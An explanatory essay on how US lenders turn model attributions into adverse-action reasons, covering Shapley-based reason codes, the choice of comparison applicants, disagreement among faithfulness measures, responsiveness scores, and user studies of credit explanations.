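An American refusal notice is roughly a feature attribution without the numbers. The lender ranks the inputs that lowered the applicant's score and sends the names of the top few. What the applicant can learn depends on how the lender ranked the inputs and how much information it drops when turning the ranking into phrases.

### From a score to a few phrases

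Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo described one procedure in detail, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. In the version that Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) set out in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, the lender takes these steps:

1. Choose an approved applicant, real or invented, to compare with the refused one.
2. Group related inputs into factors that make sense as a single reason, such as several measures of credit history.
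3. Divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors.
4. Rank the factors by their shares.
5. Report the top few to the applicant, usually in standard phrases.

The third step uses a variant of Shapley values called baseline Shapley. It fills in unknown factors with the comparison applicant's values instead of averages. For a refused applicant *x* and a comparison applicant *b*, the value of a group of factors *S* is

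$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\text{rest}}) - f(b)$$

The rest is the usual Shapley value calculation, so the shares add up to the whole gap between the two scores.

In the researchers' worked example, the lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. The comparison applicant's probability is 1.6%. The age of the credit history accounts for about 59% of the gap between one refused applicant and the comparison applicant, and the number of recent credit inquiries accounts for about 31%, so those are the reasons for the refusal. For another refused applicant, the main reason is overdue accounts, followed by the age of the credit history.

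These answers look clear partly because the example uses a single comparison applicant. The previous section showed that the refused loan applicant's main reason depends on whose averages the lender uses. With single comparison applicants, the ranking can change even among people who only just passed:

| Comparison applicant | Income | Card usage | Score | Gap due to income | Gap due to card usage |
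|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicant | 80 | 15 | 54 | 20 | **26** |
| Just approved, similar income | 44 | 54 | 20.4 | 2 | **10.4** |
| Just approved, similar card usage | 66 | 78 | 21.8 | **13** | 0.8 |

An input can't explain much of the gap between the two people if they are alike on it. When the lender compares an applicant who borrows heavily on their card with someone who does the same, card usage almost disappears as a reason.

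Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that neither method suggested in the official commentary on Regulation B uses the boundary between approval and refusal as its point of comparison. This hardly matters for the loan formula, because the average profile of applicants who just passed scores close to the pass mark. The two just-approved applicants in the table average an income of 55 and card usage of 66, which scores 21.1. In a model whose inputs interact, the average of several approved applicants could be a profile that the lender would refuse.

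Grouping also makes the final step harder. A card's balance, its limit and the share of the limit in use belong in one group because any two determine the third, so changing only one would produce a record that nobody could have. But when the group lowers a score, its Shapley value doesn't show whether the notice should mention a high balance, a low limit or high usage. The lender needs some other rule for choosing the phrase.

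### Which approved applicants to compare with

A large lender has many applicants who only just passed, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) tested how much it matters which of them a refused applicant is compared with. (Agus Sudjianto was also one of the Wells Fargo researchers.) Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records, trained a model made of many small decision trees, and set it to refuse the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each person with 50 others who had just passed. They picked the 50 either at random or by similarity, measured by how often the model's trees sorted the two people into the same final group.

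In this simulation, switching the comparison group from random people to similar people changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of comparison group affected the reasons much more than the model's errors did.

One applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of their card limit. The contributions below are in log odds (the logarithm of the odds of default), and positive numbers count against the applicant.

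| | 50 random people who just passed | 50 similar people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Their average card usage | 53% | 27% |
| Share with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of overdue accounts | **1.87** | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card borrowing | −0.07 | **1.14** |
| Contribution of age of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. With the random group, the notice would list overdue accounts and length of credit history as the reasons, even though the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. By design, the simulated formula treats a short history as less risky than a long one when card usage is high, so this applicant's long history counts against them. Nobody could guess that from the phrase "length of credit history", but a lender whose model worked this way would still have to give that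 reason.

Both overdue accounts and card borrowing raised this applicant's risk in the simulation, so neither ranking puts a harmless factor first. Sudjianto and Burakov leave the choice of comparison group to the lender's policy, which gives lenders a lot of freedom. Similar people may be a better guide to what the applicant could realistically change, but comparing the applicant with people who share a problem makes that problem look less important. A lender that wanted to keep a factor off its notices could choose a comparison group of approved applicants who have it too.

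### When measures of faithfulness disagree

A regulator might try to settle the matter by requiring the list that is most faithful to the model. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, published in November 2026, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders:

- **Infidelity** compares the attributions with how much the score really changes when the inputs change. Lower is better.
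- **Sufficiency** keeps only the top-ranked inputs and records how far the score falls. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** removes the top-ranked inputs and records how far the score falls. Higher is better.

Their example is a model with four inputs, A to D, and a score of 20. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. The table compares three explanations, with the best result on each measure in bold.

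| Attributions for A, B, C, D | Top two inputs | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The explanation in the top row gives the exact effect of removing any one input, but it ranks last on the other two measures. Input A matters a lot when the other three are present, but A and B alone produce a score of only 1. The researchers built the model to prove that such reversals are possible, so the example doesn't show how often they happen in real lending.

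Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that two of the measures must be wrong. A list of inputs can mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. Asking for an "accurate" explanation doesn't specify which meaning applies, so people have to choose one based on the explanation's purpose.

They apply this idea to the Wells Fargo procedure. Choosing the *k* factors with the largest Shapley shares turns out to be the same as choosing the notice *N* that scores highest on

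$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right)$$

Here *s* is the model's score, with higher values counting against the applicant, and *D* is a randomly drawn group of factors. The first quantity is how far the score falls when the factors in *D* take the comparison applicant's values. The second is the fraction of the notice's reasons that are in *D*. A notice does well if the score tends to fall further when *D* contains more of the notice's reasons. With the procedure written this way, we can ask whether the law supports each part of it.

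The researchers find three reasons to compare the refused applicant with someone close to the approval line. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused a person instead of approving them, one of the commentary's two methods uses people at or just above that line, and applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a comparison, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, with each input set at a favourable 75th percentile. The law doesn't require the closer comparison, since the commentary also accepts the average of all applicants. A lender that uses people near the line still has to choose among them, as the simulation showed.

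The law leaves open how to treat factors that hurt an applicant only in combination. Suppose a short credit history and high card usage together add 4 to an applicant's log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Overdue payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists overdue payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either the credit history or the card usage would remove all 4, more than fixing either of the listed factors. If the card usage figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

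Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking assigns no effect to either. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't offer a replacement rule, but they show that a lender needs a better justification than the fact that its shares add up.

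### Reasons that could not change the decision

Many applicants will read a list of reasons as a list of things to improve. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measured how often making those improvements would work. They trained models on three public lending datasets and listed the top four inputs for each refusal according to SHAP or LIME. They then tried every change to each input that a person could make, which ruled out becoming younger, for example. When changing one input necessarily changed another, they changed both.

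| Data and model | No possible change leads to approval | Changing one input can lead to approval | SHAP lists such an input | LIME lists such an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit, logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| Home equity credit, XGBoost | 53.1% | 25.3% | 17.7% | 6.8% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 7.4% | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| German credit, XGBoost | 11.8% | 68.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
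| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6% | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 11.5% | 76.0% | 56.7% | 58.2% |

All the percentages are shares of refused applicants. The remaining applicants would have to change two or more inputs at once.

For the logistic regression on home equity credit, 77.3% of the SHAP lists contained no input that could reverse the refusal by itself. This was only partly due to SHAP, because 59% of these applicants had no such input. On the German data, most refusals could be reversed by changing one input, but SHAP almost never listed it. Leaving out inputs that nobody can change, such as age, raised SHAP's success rate there from zero to 34.9% for the logistic regression.

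As a replacement, the researchers propose a responsiveness score. For input *j* of a refused applicant *x*, it is the share of the possible changes to that input that lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = P\bigl(f(x + a) = \text{approve} \,\bigm|\, a \in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

where *A* is the set of possible changes, including their side effects on other inputs. In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor has been refused. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval and scores 1. Age scores 0. The notice would list only the guarantor and the number of loans.

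The score depends on which values count as possible. For the refused loan applicant, suppose card usage can be any whole percentage from 0 to 100. Of the 100 alternatives to the current 80%, the 51 from 0 to 50 lead to approval, so card usage scores 51%. If income can be any multiple of 1,000 up to 100,000, it scores 37%, but if the limit is 200,000, it scores 68.5% and ranks first. Neither limit reflects how likely this person is to get a raise. Cheon and colleagues suggest accounting for how difficult each change is, but someone would have to estimate that difficulty.

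Applicants also need to know how to change a responsive input. The researchers trained another XGBoost model on the Give Me Some Credit data, this time keeping the exact values of inputs such as income. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them if they used 66%, but not if they used 55%. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100, and the only income change that would get them approved was a drop of at least 581. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP or LIME lists included at least one input that could reverse the refusal, kept working past some threshold, and had to move in the direction people would expect. Constraining the model so that a higher income never counts against an applicant would prevent the strangest cases.

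Lenders also couldn't simply replace their principal reasons with responsive inputs. An applicant with an income of 20 and average card usage of 30 scores 18, and cutting card usage to 25 would get them approved. Card usage is therefore responsive, but it was their income that put them below the average applicant. A notice that gave only card usage would be useful advice, but it would mislead the applicant about why they were refused. For applicants whom no change would help, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and alerting the model's developers or regulators. The alert is a good idea, but US law still requires lenders to give reasons even when the applicant can't act on them.

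### Errors and discrimination

A notice can be useful even if it offers no way to get approved. Cheon and colleagues list two other purposes, which are to reveal that a decision relied on wrong information or that it relied on a protected characteristic such as race or age. Barocas and colleagues quote a passage on what applicants should learn from a notice, and its examples include a short time living in the area and a recent job change, neither of which a person can quickly fix.

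When the concern is discrimination, the inputs an applicant can't change may be the most important ones to disclose. In one example in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, the most accurate model approves people under 60 with large savings and refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. An older applicant has no responsive inputs, so the paper's proposed method would list nothing. A notice that gave age as the reason would give the applicant grounds for a complaint, even though it wouldn't help them get approved.

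Mistakes in an applicant's data need different treatment again. The responsiveness score would never list age, because it assumes that nobody can change it, but a credit bureau can correct a wrong date of birth. If the card usage figure was mistyped, a notice that listed only "proportion of card limit used" would be enough to make a careful applicant check their statement. There is a little evidence that people want this kind of help. Kern, Dethier and colleagues (2023), in *Peeking Inside the Schufa Blackbox*, asked eight students to imagine what tenants and landlords would want to know about German credit scores. Students in both roles asked how to recognise errors, though none was responding to a real refusal by a landlord or lender.

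This is a strong reply to anyone who would judge notices only by whether they help people get approved, but it doesn't show that current notices serve the other purposes well. An applicant can't find a mistake in an input that the ranking left out. Shanklin and colleagues also note that the duty to give reasons mainly discourages lenders from using a protected characteristic directly, not from using factors that happen to exclude one group.

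### What people make of credit explanations

No published experiment seems to have given people real or realistic refusal notices and tested whether they could predict what would change the decision. Several studies come close to testing part of this.

The closest study is the credit-limit experiment by Xuan and colleagues, whose participants often read more into a SHAP chart than it contained. The setting is close to that of a real notice because Regulation B counts refusing a request for a higher limit as an adverse action. In interviews before the experiment, nine participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, much like one a European lender might give. All nine understood which changes would produce the better score and that the changes had to be made together. But seven also assumed that the inputs in the smallest set of changes had mattered most to the original score. People may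 therefore learn from such a letter what to change but still misunderstand why the lender refused.

In Sovrano and Vitali (2021), *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, 97 people read about a bank customer, John, whose loan application an AI system had refused. Some got a fixed explanation, meant to suggest how John could improve his chances, and could search the web. Others got a version of it with terms they could click to read more, and they answered more of seven questions correctly. The questions covered topics such as what the system had decided, what a credit inquiry is and how an account becomes delinquent. Because none was about what John would have to change, the study tested whether people understood the vocabulary of a credit explanation, not whether they could use it to predict a decision.

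In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP values and examples of similar applicants who got a different result. They collected nine questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and they didn't think any method clearly satisfied the GDPR. They judged whether an explanation complied by how well it would let a person exercise their rights, for instance by contesting the decision. This is a small group, but if specialists struggle with these explanations, ordinary borrowers probably will too.

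Choosing inputs with familiar names may help a little. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, with models that predicted whether customers would leave a phone company and whether patients smoked. They asked people how understandable each input was, then trained one model on the five most informative inputs and another on inputs that were both informative and easy to understand. For smoking, the second model used age and weight instead of two blood measurements. The models were about equally accurate.

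Sixty people compared written explanations from the two models and chose the one they understood better. They chose the explanation from the model with familiar inputs 62% of the time for phone customers and 67% for smoking. When another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time, the ratings barely differed. The researchers didn't test whether anyone actually understood the explanations. Familiar inputs are worth trying in credit models, which have plenty of obscure ones, but a lender has to build the model on them, because swapping them into the notice afterwards would make the reasons false.

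Another study, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), measured only how well people felt they understood. Its 128 participants looked at charts explaining AI predictions, including one about credit risk. Adding explanations written by a language model raised their average rating of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5. The earlier experiments showed that such ratings are a poor guide to what people can predict.

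Until someone runs the experiment, the loan formula gives some idea of what a notice could achieve. The table compares the two replies from the previous section: the American notice, which names only card usage and income, and the European letter, which also says the applicant would be approved at a usage of 50%.

| Question | From the American notice | From the European letter |
|---|---|---|
| Would the lender approve someone with an income of 50 and card usage of 60? | Can't tell | Can't tell |
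| Would it approve this applicant with card usage of 45? | Can't tell | Yes |
| Would it approve this applicant with card usage of 60? | Can't tell | Can't tell, unless 50% is the highest usage that passes |
| Would it approve this applicant with an income of 60? | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Which input lowered the score most? | One of the two, but the order may mean nothing | Can't tell |
| Could the refusal rest on a mistake? | Check both figures | Check both figures |

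An experiment could give one group the notice, another the letter and a third only the refusal. All three would then answer questions like these, with "can't tell" as an option. Some participants should also get a copy of the application with a wrong figure in it, to see whether the reasons help them find the error. On the what-if questions, people with the American notice might do no better than those who see only the refusal, because most people already know that lenders prefer a higher income and less debt.
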